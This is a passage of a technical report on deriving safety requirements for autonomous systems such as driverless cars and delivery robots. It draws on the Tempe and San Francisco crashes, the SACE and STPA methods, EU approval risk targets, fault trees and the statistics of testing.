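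The missing requirement was also one cause among many. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. It also concluded that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

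### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet while she was pinned between the wheels. She survived with severe injuries.

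The main technical findings come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. According to the summary in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where the woman was and incorrectly identified both which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. Together these errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

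Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. An engineer asked to define a safe state might well have made this a requirement, which would work well for many side impacts but terribly when a person is under the car.

A rule against moving while a person is under the vehicle might not have helped here, since the software had lost track of where she was. It would be safer to require the car to stay where it is after any collision involving a person, until the software or a remote operator has confirmed that nobody is underneath or touching it. A human driver who felt a bump and saw someone disappear under the bonnet would similarly get out and look. The requirement would also have to cover doubtful cases, such as when the sensors give conflicting readings of what the car has hit.

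Cruise said the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators and the media. In a commentary on the review for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered none of General Motors' internal discussions.

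These reviews are less independent than the NTSB's work in Tempe. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that several government agencies, including the federal road safety regulator and the Department of Justice, were still investigating when the reviews came out in January 2024. Exponent's findings explain why the car moved, but a company-commissioned review is weaker evidence on whether management should have caught the problem earlier.

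### The case against detailed requirements

A sceptic could use both accidents to argue that specific requirements are dangerous. Uber's one-second delay was specific enough to check by timing it, and in Tempe the software applied it exactly. If an authority had certified the car against a long list of such requirements, the certificate would have made the car look safer than it was.

Adding more requirements won't make the list complete. ISO 21448, a car safety standard discussed by Burton and McDermid, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera performing badly in poor light. Developers following it look for conditions that expose the system's weaknesses, and argue that any conditions they haven't found are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. The standard doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit for "sufficiently", and Burton and McDermid think that some unknown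 conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems. This is a problem if, as Warg, Skoglund and colleagues say in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, a complete set of top-level safety requirements is key to ensuring safety.

Adler and Klaes explain how an auditor can work carefully and still give false assurance. The auditor can check every document that a standard calls for, but the reasons those documents should show that the system is safe are usually left implicit. Those reasons may depend on an old assumption, for instance that safety functions are fairly simple. If that assumption no longer holds, even flawless paperwork can provide very little evidence of safety.

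These are good reasons to distrust a completed checklist, but leaving the terms open wouldn't have helped either victim. Software has to do something when a person steps into the road. If no requirement specifies what, a programmer decides while writing the code, or the behavior follows from the examples in the training data. The same choice still gets made, but nobody outside the team knows it has been.

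This is roughly what happened in Tempe. Uber's engineers built software that assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk, and no authority had to approve that. The NTSB found that the federal government's guidance offered no way to evaluate an automated driving system. It recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission and submit a plan for managing the risks of a crash, and that a group of experts evaluate each application. If Uber had had to write down how its software treated people outside crosswalks, a reviewer would have had a fair chance of objecting, whereas a promise of "acceptably safe behaviour" would have given the reviewer nothing specific to object to.

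Review helps only if the reviewers are good at it and have enough time. Burton and colleagues suggest using reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. People who know the technology and the setting, and who have nothing to gain from a particular answer, would judge borderline cases, such as whether a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They would compare those judgements with their broader principles and revise either until the two were consistent. Simulations could supply the cases. Ideally, regulators would oversee the process, though Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a significant change for most of them.

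No panel can review a situation that nobody has thought of, so Burton and McDermid want systems to be able to handle unexpected situations and to be checked continually after deployment. Burton and colleagues also expect developers to keep amending the specification once they see how a system behaves in use. The general objective is still useful at that point because it gives a regulator grounds to reject a requirement even when a car meets it perfectly. Cruise's car could have passed every test of its ability to pull over even though its developers had failed to define acceptably safe behaviour after a collision.

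## From operating domain and hazards to system requirements

To avoid Cruise's mistake, a developer has to identify, before the car is on the road, the situations in which it shouldn't pull over. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for doing this in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE starts from a concept for an autonomous system and works down to requirements for its sub-systems. It supplements a company's ordinary safety engineering, so the team still has to deal with conventional hazards in the usual way.

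SACE has eight stages. The first seven produce the requirements, and the eighth checks the system against them. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the eighth stage, so the other seven are close to what York published in 2022.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Concept for the system | Defines what the system does on its own, where, and in which situations | Capabilities, operating domain, operating scenarios |
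| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Operating domain and scenarios | Analyses interactions and decisions | Checked list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Results of stages 1 and 2, definition of "sufficiently safe" | Specifies how the whole system must behave | Safe operating concept and its justification |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements from the level above, design at this level | Divides the requirements among the parts | Requirements for each part |
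| 5. Design | Requirements for this level | Chooses and reviews a design | Design, record of decisions, independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Design, operating domain | Looks for dangerous things the design could do | Changes to the design, requirements or operating concept |
| 7. Outside the domain | Operating domain, what lies beyond it, risks that stakeholders accept | Plans for leaving the domain | Tested strategy for keeping risk to a minimum |

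Teams go back and forth between stages, because a design choice at stage 5 can create a hazard that nobody could have listed at stage 2. Each stage also supplies part of the system's safety case.

In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, several of whom helped write SACE, admit that York has less experience with SACE than with AMLAS, its companion guidance on machine learning. They also say that neither specifies precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

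*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the best worked example, a small one about robots that deliver packages in a university building. Its method closely matches the second stage of SACE, which the same three researchers also helped write.

### Stage 1: what the robot does, and where

The building has three floors of offices, laboratories and meeting rooms, with a goods lift and a reception area. Anyone inside can call a robot, load a package and send it to someone else. A building management system opens doors and operates the lift, and a central server assigns jobs, but each robot controls its own movement.

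The team first lists what the robot does without help. The office robot that Hawkins and colleagues use as an example can't load or unload packages, so its safety depends partly on a person loading it properly. The list has to make clear what the robot is responsible for and what people are responsible for.

The next step is to describe the operating domain, and the hard part is choosing the level of detail. For an office robot, "walls" and "doors" are too coarse because a laser scanner may not detect translucent material, so the description should include what they are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse, and the description should list children and adults separately. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, and too many make the analysis unmanageable.

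Operating scenarios describe what the system does over time within that domain. Osborne and colleagues split package delivery into requesting the robot, loading it, travelling and unloading. They listed six complications that could arise on the way: a moving object, a stationary object, a forbidden zone, a lift, a doorway and a blind corner. Experienced people should review such a list, and the team can compare it with simulations and with records from systems already in use.

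### Stage 2: from a decision to a hazard

At this stage the team breaks each scenario into steps and identifies where the robot needs a fact, such as whether there is a blind corner ahead, or has to make a choice, such as whether to slow down. Separating facts from choices helps because a system can get the facts right and still choose badly. For example, an insulin pump might correctly detect that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keep the infusion at its current rate.

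A delivery robot can change only its speed and direction. Osborne and colleagues therefore gave it four options at a blind corner: carry on, carry on more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait. They combined each option with whether a blind corner was really there and whether the robot's internal model of its surroundings included one. In each case there was also a stationary object in the robot's path. These are some of the results:

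| Blind corner there? | In the robot's model? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carry on at the same speed | Collision hazard |
| Yes | Yes | Take another route | Correct |
| Yes | No | Carry on at the same speed | Hazardous |
| Yes | No | Carry on more slowly | Hazardous, but perhaps less severe |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Possibly unsafe, because the stop is sudden |
| No | No | Carry on at the same speed | Correct |

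The team then writes each dangerous combination in a standard form with three parts. For the robot that carries on at the same speed, they are:

- the operating scenario: "the robot is travelling to its destination"
- the state of the environment: "approaching a blind corner with a static object in its intended path"
- the decision: "the robot continues at current speed"

This wording leaves out whether the robot had detected the corner. Missing a corner and ignoring one can lead to the same collision, so Hawkins and colleagues treat an error in the robot's model as a possible cause of the hazard, not part of its description. They also suggest recording how severe the outcome could be. A collision that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the robot hit either of them faster.

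The outcome column depends on judgement, and the York researchers have not always classified similar outcomes the same way. In the 2022 analysis, a robot that correctly detects the corner and stops is "safe but inefficient". In SACE, a robot that stops for an object in its path is a possible obstruction hazard. The difference matters because Osborne and colleagues drop safe outcomes from further analysis. A robot stopped in a corridor is usually harmless but would be a hazard during a fire evacuation.

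HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a common technique in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other than" to every element of a design and ask what could go wrong. To save work, Osborne and colleagues dropped the safe outcomes and applied it only to points that could contribute to a dangerous decision. Their analysis led to 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. For comparison, they also ran HAZOP on every point, which filled 834 lines and produced no further requirements for the robots.

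That is encouraging, but the result comes from one robot in one controllable building. Both analyses also used the same diagrams of the robot's task, so neither would have caught a complication missing from the diagrams. The researchers do not yet claim that the method works elsewhere.

### STPA: accidents in which nothing fails

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that break. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also looks for harm caused by parts that work as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars move this way on a ferry, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferries couldn't unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

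The Mars Polar Lander is a more serious example. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers expected but had not mentioned in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

STPA has four steps, which the handbook illustrates with an airliner's automatic brakes:

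1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as too little deceleration after landing.
2. It draws the system as a set of controllers, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Here the flight crew supervise a brake controller, which operates the wheel brakes.
3. It looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. A command can be missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied for too long or too short a time.
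4. It works out why each unsafe action might happen. The cause could be a broken part, a flawed rule, missing feedback or a wrong picture of the situation.

The team can turn an unsafe control action into a requirement by reversing it. For example, if it is unsafe when the controller "provides the Brake control action too late (>TBD seconds) after touchdown", then the controller "must provide the Brake control action within TBD seconds after touchdown". TBD stands for "to be determined". The team learns from STPA that the requirement needs a time limit, but someone still has to choose the limit.

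Osborne and colleagues' table of decisions for the delivery robot treats slowing down as a choice made at one moment. An analyst using STPA would also consider a robot that starts to slow too late, or speeds up again before its sensors can see round the corner. The analyst would have to examine how the robot and the building management system work together, because both can reduce the robot's speed and each might have been designed on the assumption that the other would do it.

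Some fixes add a controller. For example, if pilots judge distances unreliably, the team might add an automatic warning and then repeat the analysis with the warning included, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses the same method to derive safety requirements for a robot that assists with breast scans.

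Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson developed the method, and the handbook supports this claim only by pointing to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The claim about cost is harder to accept, because *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could generate 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios explaining them. A heavy workload strengthens that paper's case for using language models to do some of the work, but the multiplication is easy to check.

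STPA deliberately assumes the worst case, so it doesn't rank these scenarios by likelihood, and it keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), STPA's steps correspond clearly to the engineered parts of a traditional system, but analysts have to reinterpret them for a neural network that has learned to control a system.

SACE doesn't require STPA. Hawkins and colleagues list it as one option for analysing what happens outside the operating domain, but it would be useful at stage 2 as well.

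### Stage 3: the safe operating concept

The safe operating concept describes how the whole system must behave to control the hazards from stage 2. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of requirements and, if necessary, tighter limits on where and how the system may operate when something goes wrong. For a driverless car, McDermid and colleagues would include a requirement to give way to emergency services, and note that Cruise's cars had not always done so.

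For the blind corner, Osborne and colleagues arrived at six requirements:

| Requirement | Can a tester check it? |
|---|---|
| The robot "shall take into account blind corners" when it plans a route | Not until someone defines "take into account" |
| It "shall reduce its speed to 0.25m per second when approaching a blind corner" | Yes, once someone defines "approaching" |
| It "shall provide audio and visual alerts" on the approach | Yes, once someone sets the volume and brightness |
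| The building management system "shall enforce robot speed reductions" near blind corners | Yes, for corners on the building plan |
| The robot "shall be aware of blind corners on its planned path" | Not without a detection distance and an error rate |
| It "shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners" | A test can find a false detection, but can't show that there will never be one |

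Only one of the six requirements contains a number. Osborne and colleagues accept that requirements often need numerical limits and that these are hard to set, because the distance at which a robot must detect an object depends on the robot's size, speed and brakes. They left that problem for later work.

The speed limit also leaves some risk. In the researchers' table, a robot that detects the corner and continues more slowly is still hazardous, though the collision may be less severe. A limit of 0.25 metres per second is well below walking pace, so it may be slow enough, depending on what counts as sufficiently safe.

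Hawkins and colleagues assume in SACE that an acceptable definition exists, and they explain why one is hard to write. People may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, for instance, and the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. When Britain's Law Commission asked the public how safe a driverless car should be compared with a human driver, none of its three options won a majority. A team can therefore follow SACE carefully and still have no basis for choosing 0.25 over 0.5, unless it has another source, such as a numerical risk target.

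As with objective PLT1-2, requirements at this stage should describe behaviour visible from outside the system. To help with wording, SACE recommends sentence templates built on "when", "while" and "if". The speed requirement could then become "While the robot is within one metre of a blind corner, it shall travel at no more than 0.25 metres per second." A template makes the requirement's structure clear, but the team still needs a project dictionary to define its terms. Osborne and colleagues, for example, define a blind corner as any corner the robot can't see around, including one created by a bag left beside a desk.

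SACE's examples vary in how easy they are to check. An excavator must never exceed its maximum tilting angle, which an engineer can measure. The requirement that the alarms on an insulin pump must not "unnecessarily distract or disturb ICU nurses" is closer to a general objective.

If part of the system fails, the concept can confine the system to a *reduced operating domain*. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might drive slowly enough to take its passengers somewhere safe using only short-range sensors. The developer could also restrict what the system does. On a motorway with emergency roadworks, a car might keep itself in lane and leave everything else to the driver.

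These restrictions need their own hazard analysis. In one of SACE's examples, an insulin pump that loses its connection to the patient's records must not change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a clinician intervenes. But SACE also lists keeping the rate constant while blood sugar rises as an example of a hazardous scenario. The restriction is safe only if the clinician arrives in time, so the hospital also needs a requirement for how quickly the clinician must arrive.

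### Stage 4: passing requirements down

The safe operating concept applies to the whole robot, but engineers build it in parts. Stage 4 therefore uses the flow-down familiar from aviation, dividing requirements among smaller and smaller parts until every part is ready to build. A car's control system, for example, contains perception software, which contains separate software for detecting objects and predicting their movement. The number of requirements grows at each level.

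Some made-up figures show how this could work for the robot. Suppose it normally travels at 1 metre per second, slows down at 0.5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to react. It must be down to 0.25 metres per second by the time it is one metre from the corner. The distance it needs for braking is

(1² − 0.25²) ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94 metres.

It also travels 0.5 metres while reacting. Adding the final metre gives 2.44 metres, so the perception software might be required to report every blind corner at least 2.5 metres ahead. On a wet floor that halved the robot's deceleration, it would need almost 3.4 metres. An engineer who saw only the 2.5-metre figure would not know that it was calculated for a dry floor.

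Intent can also get lost if the perception team meets its requirement by loading every corner from the building plan into the robot's memory. Each requirement would trace back to the one above, and the robot would pass its tests, but it would not slow down for the corner made by the bag. To cover that case, Osborne and colleagues say the robot has to sense the blockage, for instance by using a depth camera to detect that it can't see as far as it normally can from that spot.

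Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that some information always stays implicit, partly because engineers can't know which details matter until they have made later design decisions. They would therefore have the team explain why the lower-level requirements are enough to satisfy each higher-level one, rather than merely record a link between them. A reviewer can then challenge the explanation, but still has to think of any detail the team missed.

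### Stages 5 and 6: what else could the design do?

Stages 4, 5 and 6 repeat at each level of the design. In stage 5, the team chooses a design that can meet the requirements, records its main decisions, and has someone independent review them. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may need to come from another organisation.

The design has to cope with known faults and, as far as possible, with unexpected events. Duplicate parts can share a weakness, as when classifiers are trained on the same data, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend making them different, for example by using separate teams or separate specifications. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend a monitor that checks the system's behaviour while it runs. Deciding what limits the monitor should enforce is difficult, but developers can take them from the safe operating concept and the hazardous scenarios.

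Stage 6 is necessary because a design can meet every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous. Before the team has chosen components, it can use HAZOP with guidewords adapted to perception. "Part of" might mean that the system detects only part of an object, and "other than" that it mistakes one thing for another. SACE suggests adding "intermittent", which describes the problem in Tempe, where Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Another suggested addition is "erroneous but credible".

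Some failures become apparent only when the team has chosen the parts. In one example, a shuttle's cameras measure its distance from the footpath, but they work badly when strong sunlight arrives at a sharp angle to the road. The shuttle could then drive too close to pedestrians. The team could add a different kind of sensor, write another requirement or restrict where the shuttle operates. If the team changes the design, it has to repeat the analysis, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

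### Stage 7: leaving the operating domain

Every requirement so far assumes that the system is inside its operating domain. Stage 7 covers situations outside it, such as a car caught in a flash flood or a farm robot approved for rain but not snow that encounters sleet. The team describes these situations, analyses their hazards, and decides how the system should respond.

The system has to recognise that it has left its operating domain, or is about to, before it can respond. Its sensors may not measure the condition that defines the boundary. For example, a car approved for rain up to a certain intensity might instead treat its automatic windscreen wipers' switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This is acceptable if the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the approved maximum.

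Developers can also build a safety margin into a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone approved for winds below 15 km/h and gusts of up to 20 km/h, whose software uses a single wind limit of 12 km/h. This is stricter than the approved conditions if the limit applies to gusts too. If it applied only to the average wind, the drone could take off in an average wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h, which exceed the approved limit.

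The boundary of an operating domain can be complicated. For example, a program that looks for tumours might have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, which leaves a gap between the two ranges. When conditions hover around a limit, the system can switch repeatedly between "inside" and "outside". Making it stay "outside" for a minimum time prevents this. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so the guidance also calls for simulation and analysis where testing is not enough.

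Testing doesn't help if the system can't sense the relevant condition. The developer then has to add a sensor, find a reliable substitute measurement, or redefine the domain in terms of something the system can detect. For example, "no snow" is a poor boundary for a robot that can't tell snow from sleet. "Above 4°C" might be better because a thermometer can check it, although the robot would lose some working days.

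Once outside its operating domain, the system follows a *minimum risk strategy*. The best option is often to return to the domain, as when a robot submarine that has sunk too deep rises to its permitted depth. A car can't change the weather that put it outside its domain, so it needs another plan. Handing over to a person is less reliable than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom practise.

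A handover can fail if an autonomous ship approved for wide channels keeps control after the channel becomes too narrow, or if it hands over to a crew who aren't ready. Under SACE, the team lists every possible change between autonomous and human control, both inside and outside the operating domain. Switching to autonomous control outside the domain should never happen, and the team has to guard against it.

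### Scenarios nobody thought of

A system can also meet an unforeseen situation inside its operating domain. Even a perfect version of stage 7 would not help then, because the system has not crossed a boundary. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario for an open environment such as a city street. A scenario missing from stage 1 gets no hazard analysis and no requirement.

STPA also relies on the analyst to think of the situations that make a command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say that its categories of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this means only that every unsafe command fits into one of them.

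A decision table could easily represent the San Francisco crash. After the collision, the car could stay where it was or pull over. A person was under the car, but the software's model contained only a side impact. Anyone who saw a row with this combination would mark pulling over as hazardous. However, the table would include that row only if someone had listed "person under the car" as a possible state of the environment, and no step in the method guarantees this.

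A competent stage 1 should have caught Uber's omission, since the company already knew about jaywalkers.

Experience in service can reveal other missing scenarios, but SACE covers only work done before deployment. The company operating the system needs a separate process for identifying new hazardous scenarios and reporting them to the engineers who write the requirements.

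## From acceptable risk to numerical requirements

To justify a limit such as the delivery robot's 0.25 metres per second, a team needs to know how much risk is acceptable, preferably as a number. It can then divide that number among the hazards, and each hazard's share among the parts of the system. This tells the engineers writing the camera software, for example, how often the software may fail to detect a person.

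### Three ways to choose the number

**Comparison with people or existing systems.** French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires new medical devices to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes comparison with average human performance as a promising way to set targets for many autonomous systems. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly favoured what *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) calls a "positive risk balance", in which automated cars do statistically better than human drivers.

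This approach is easy to defend in public because people already live with the risk posed by the human the machine replaces. But someone has to choose which human to compare the machine with. The average for all drivers includes crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver is a much stricter standard. The studies of self-driving cars that Dong and colleagues cite use targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer.

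A regulator can set a fixed maximum rate of deaths or injuries. One principle for choosing the rate, minimum endogenous mortality, requires that a new system not add significantly to the natural death rate of the part of the population least likely to die. A fixed rate suits systems that have no human equivalent, and it gives every developer the same target.

The principle of **as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP)** comes from British law, and industries such as nuclear energy use it. Developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of reducing it further are no longer reasonable. For example, if a cheap extra radar would halve the remaining risk of a shuttle, ALARP requires the developer to add it even if the shuttle already meets a fixed target. However, ALARP gives engineers no number to start from, because the result depends on which safeguards exist and what they cost.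 A developer can combine the two approaches by treating the fixed target as the maximum risk and then applying ALARP to reduce it further.

### The EU's indicative rate

Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria. It must take into account, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an "indicative" value that manufacturers could consider for market introduction. People often quote this figure as the EU's target for driverless vehicles, but it is not a limit. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

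The footnote remains in the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them in March 2026, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, but did not change the annex containing the footnote.

For other driverless vehicles, the small-series scheme still limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. If 1,500 cars each drove for 4,000 hours a year, they would drive for a total of six million hours a year. At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would kill one person about every 20 months on average.

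The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, explained in 2024 guidance that the figure comes from data on existing road accidents and does not reflect careful driving or the state of the art. A manufacturer that copied the footnote would be using only one of the three things it must consider under the regulation. The JRC also suggests that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice, and notes that society tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by conventional ones.

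A car could be safer than a human driver overall, because it saves many lives on fast roads, and still be more dangerous outside schools. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation guards against this by requiring the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. However, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics, because the regulation does not clearly define which kinds of harm count.

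### Requirements with a pass or fail result

The regulation also contains numbers that a test engineer can use directly. In urban and rural driving, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact.

The requirement for vehicles that cut in comes from the physics of braking. It uses *time to collision*, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The values in the regulation match this formula:

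minimum time to collision = *v* ÷ 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* ÷ 2

Here *v* is how much faster the automated car is travelling, *β* is its maximum deceleration, *ρ* is the time it takes to start braking, and *τ* is the time its brakes take to reach full force. For a difference of 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), the regulation assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a brake build-up of 0.3 seconds. The result is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. If the other vehicle cuts in with more than 1.64 seconds to spare, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated car must avoid the collision.

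A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard as a car without throwing them over. The regulation assumes the bus decelerates at 2.4 metres per second squared, which raises the threshold to 3.63 seconds. The bus therefore has to avoid fewer of these collisions than the car.

Requirements like these leave gaps. The car in Tempe was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian, just outside the range of the 60 km/h rule. The JRC expects manufacturers to estimate the *residual risk* from situations that the explicit requirements don't cover, or in which a collision is unavoidable, and to compare the total with their acceptance criterion, so that the overall rate serves as a check on what the specific requirements have missed.

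### Dividing the risk with a fault tree

Engineers can use a *fault tree* to turn an overall rate into a requirement for one component. This diagram starts with an accident and works down through the failures that could cause it. If several failures must happen together, an AND gate joins them, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. If any one failure is enough, an OR gate joins them, and engineers add their probabilities if the failures are rare.

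The following example is invented. The developer of the hospital shuttle accepts a total of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allows a tenth of that, 10⁻⁸, for one hazard: hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road. This happens in front of the shuttle twice an hour. For a collision to occur, the pedestrian detector has to miss the person and the other safeguards, such as a separate radar that triggers the brakes, have to fail as well. They fail once in 100 times. To be cautious, the developer counts every collision as fatal. If *m* is the proportion of encounters in which the detector misses the person, then

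2 × *m* × 0.01 ≤ 10⁻⁸, so *m* ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The detector may miss at most one pedestrian in two million. That is a specific requirement, but it depends heavily on the other figures:

| Assumption changed | Detector may miss at most |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 million |
| Safeguards fail once in 1,000 times | 1 in 200,000 |
| Only one collision in ten is fatal | 1 in 200,000 |
| 20 encounters an hour | 1 in 20 million |

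The developer can choose which component to improve. If the detector can't meet its target of one in two million, a better radar brake might be cheaper than more training data. Dong and colleagues recommend what-if calculations like this to find the most practical set of targets. They expect developers to retrain a learned component several times before it meets its target.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They use a HAZOP study to identify what could go wrong, then arrange the causes and consequences into chains of events, which become branches of the fault tree. In one chain, the robot's camera software misclassifies the object it is inspecting, and the robot ends up too close to it. Setting the number at the top of the tree is harder. They would base it on the performance of human divers and remote operators,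 but there may not be enough data, and they urge the industry to start collecting some.

### Why nobody can simply test the top number

A developer might prefer to skip the fault tree and drive until the record proves the car safe. Suppose fatal accidents happen at random at a rate of *p* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*pT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*, the developer needs this probability to be 5% or less. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *pT* has to be about 3, so the test takes

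*T* ≈ 3 ÷ *p* hours.

Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour requires 30 million hours without a death. The fleet of 1,500 cars would need five years, and strictly speaking nobody could change the software in that time. A single death would raise the total to about 47 million hours. A car that only just meets the target would fail the test 95% of the time, because it would cause three deaths in 30 million hours on average.

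Testing the parts separately takes much less driving. The developer would need 300 million hours without a death to test the shuttle's pedestrian hazard directly. Testing the detector alone would take six million encounters without a miss, or three million hours at two encounters an hour. Testing the safeguards would take only 300 successful trials. The JRC accepts this kind of decomposition if the system's design shows that the failures are sufficiently independent.

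Three million hours is still a long time, so the JRC also describes two uses of simulation. A manufacturer can simulate many versions of each traffic scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can also run the new software on complete recordings of past test drives and compare the estimated collisions with those of human drivers. Both are far quicker than driving, but the results depend on how well the simulation represents traffic and sensor weaknesses.

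### What crash records can show

Crash records are much better evidence about common accidents than about rare ones. Uber made about 50,000 test drives along the Tempe route. Even if none had killed anyone, the record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the cars caused fewer than about one death per 17,000 trips. Uber also had operators behind the wheel, so its record would not have shown what the software could do alone.

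A hypothetical driverless fleet has driven five million hours. On the same streets, human drivers cause ten injury crashes per million hours and one death per ten million hours. At those rates, the fleet would have had about 50 injury crashes. If it had only 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the company could reasonably claim that its cars injured fewer people. But having no deaths would be almost no evidence that they caused fewer deaths, because human drivers would have a 61% chance of the same result over as many hours.

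The company can't assume that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths, because its cars may not crash in the same ways as human drivers do. Cruise's taxi, for example, ran over a person and then pulled to the side of the road with the victim still under the car, which few human drivers would do.

The comparison with human drivers can also be unfair. A driverless taxi that avoids snow and motorways needs to be compared with human drivers on the same streets in the same weather. According to the JRC, however, it is not simple to extract crash data that match the conditions in which an automated vehicle will operate. Databases record injury severity differently and contain few of the most severe crashes.

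Regulators also have to make their first decision before a large fleet exists. Crash records from test drives can help rule out a car that is clearly worse than a human driver at common tasks, but they can't establish that it meets the 10⁻⁷ requirement.

### Measuring a learned component

Dong and colleagues propose a way to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. Ordinary test accuracy counts every test image equally. Their method also considers how often each kind of input will occur and whether small changes to it cause mistakes. It has four steps:

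1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells, so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall into each cell. This distribution is the *operational profile*.
3. Test many slightly different inputs within each cell to estimate how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

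The probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong is *λ* = Σ *Opᵢ* × *λᵢ*, where *Opᵢ* is the probability that the input comes from cell *i* and *λᵢ* is the error rate in that cell.

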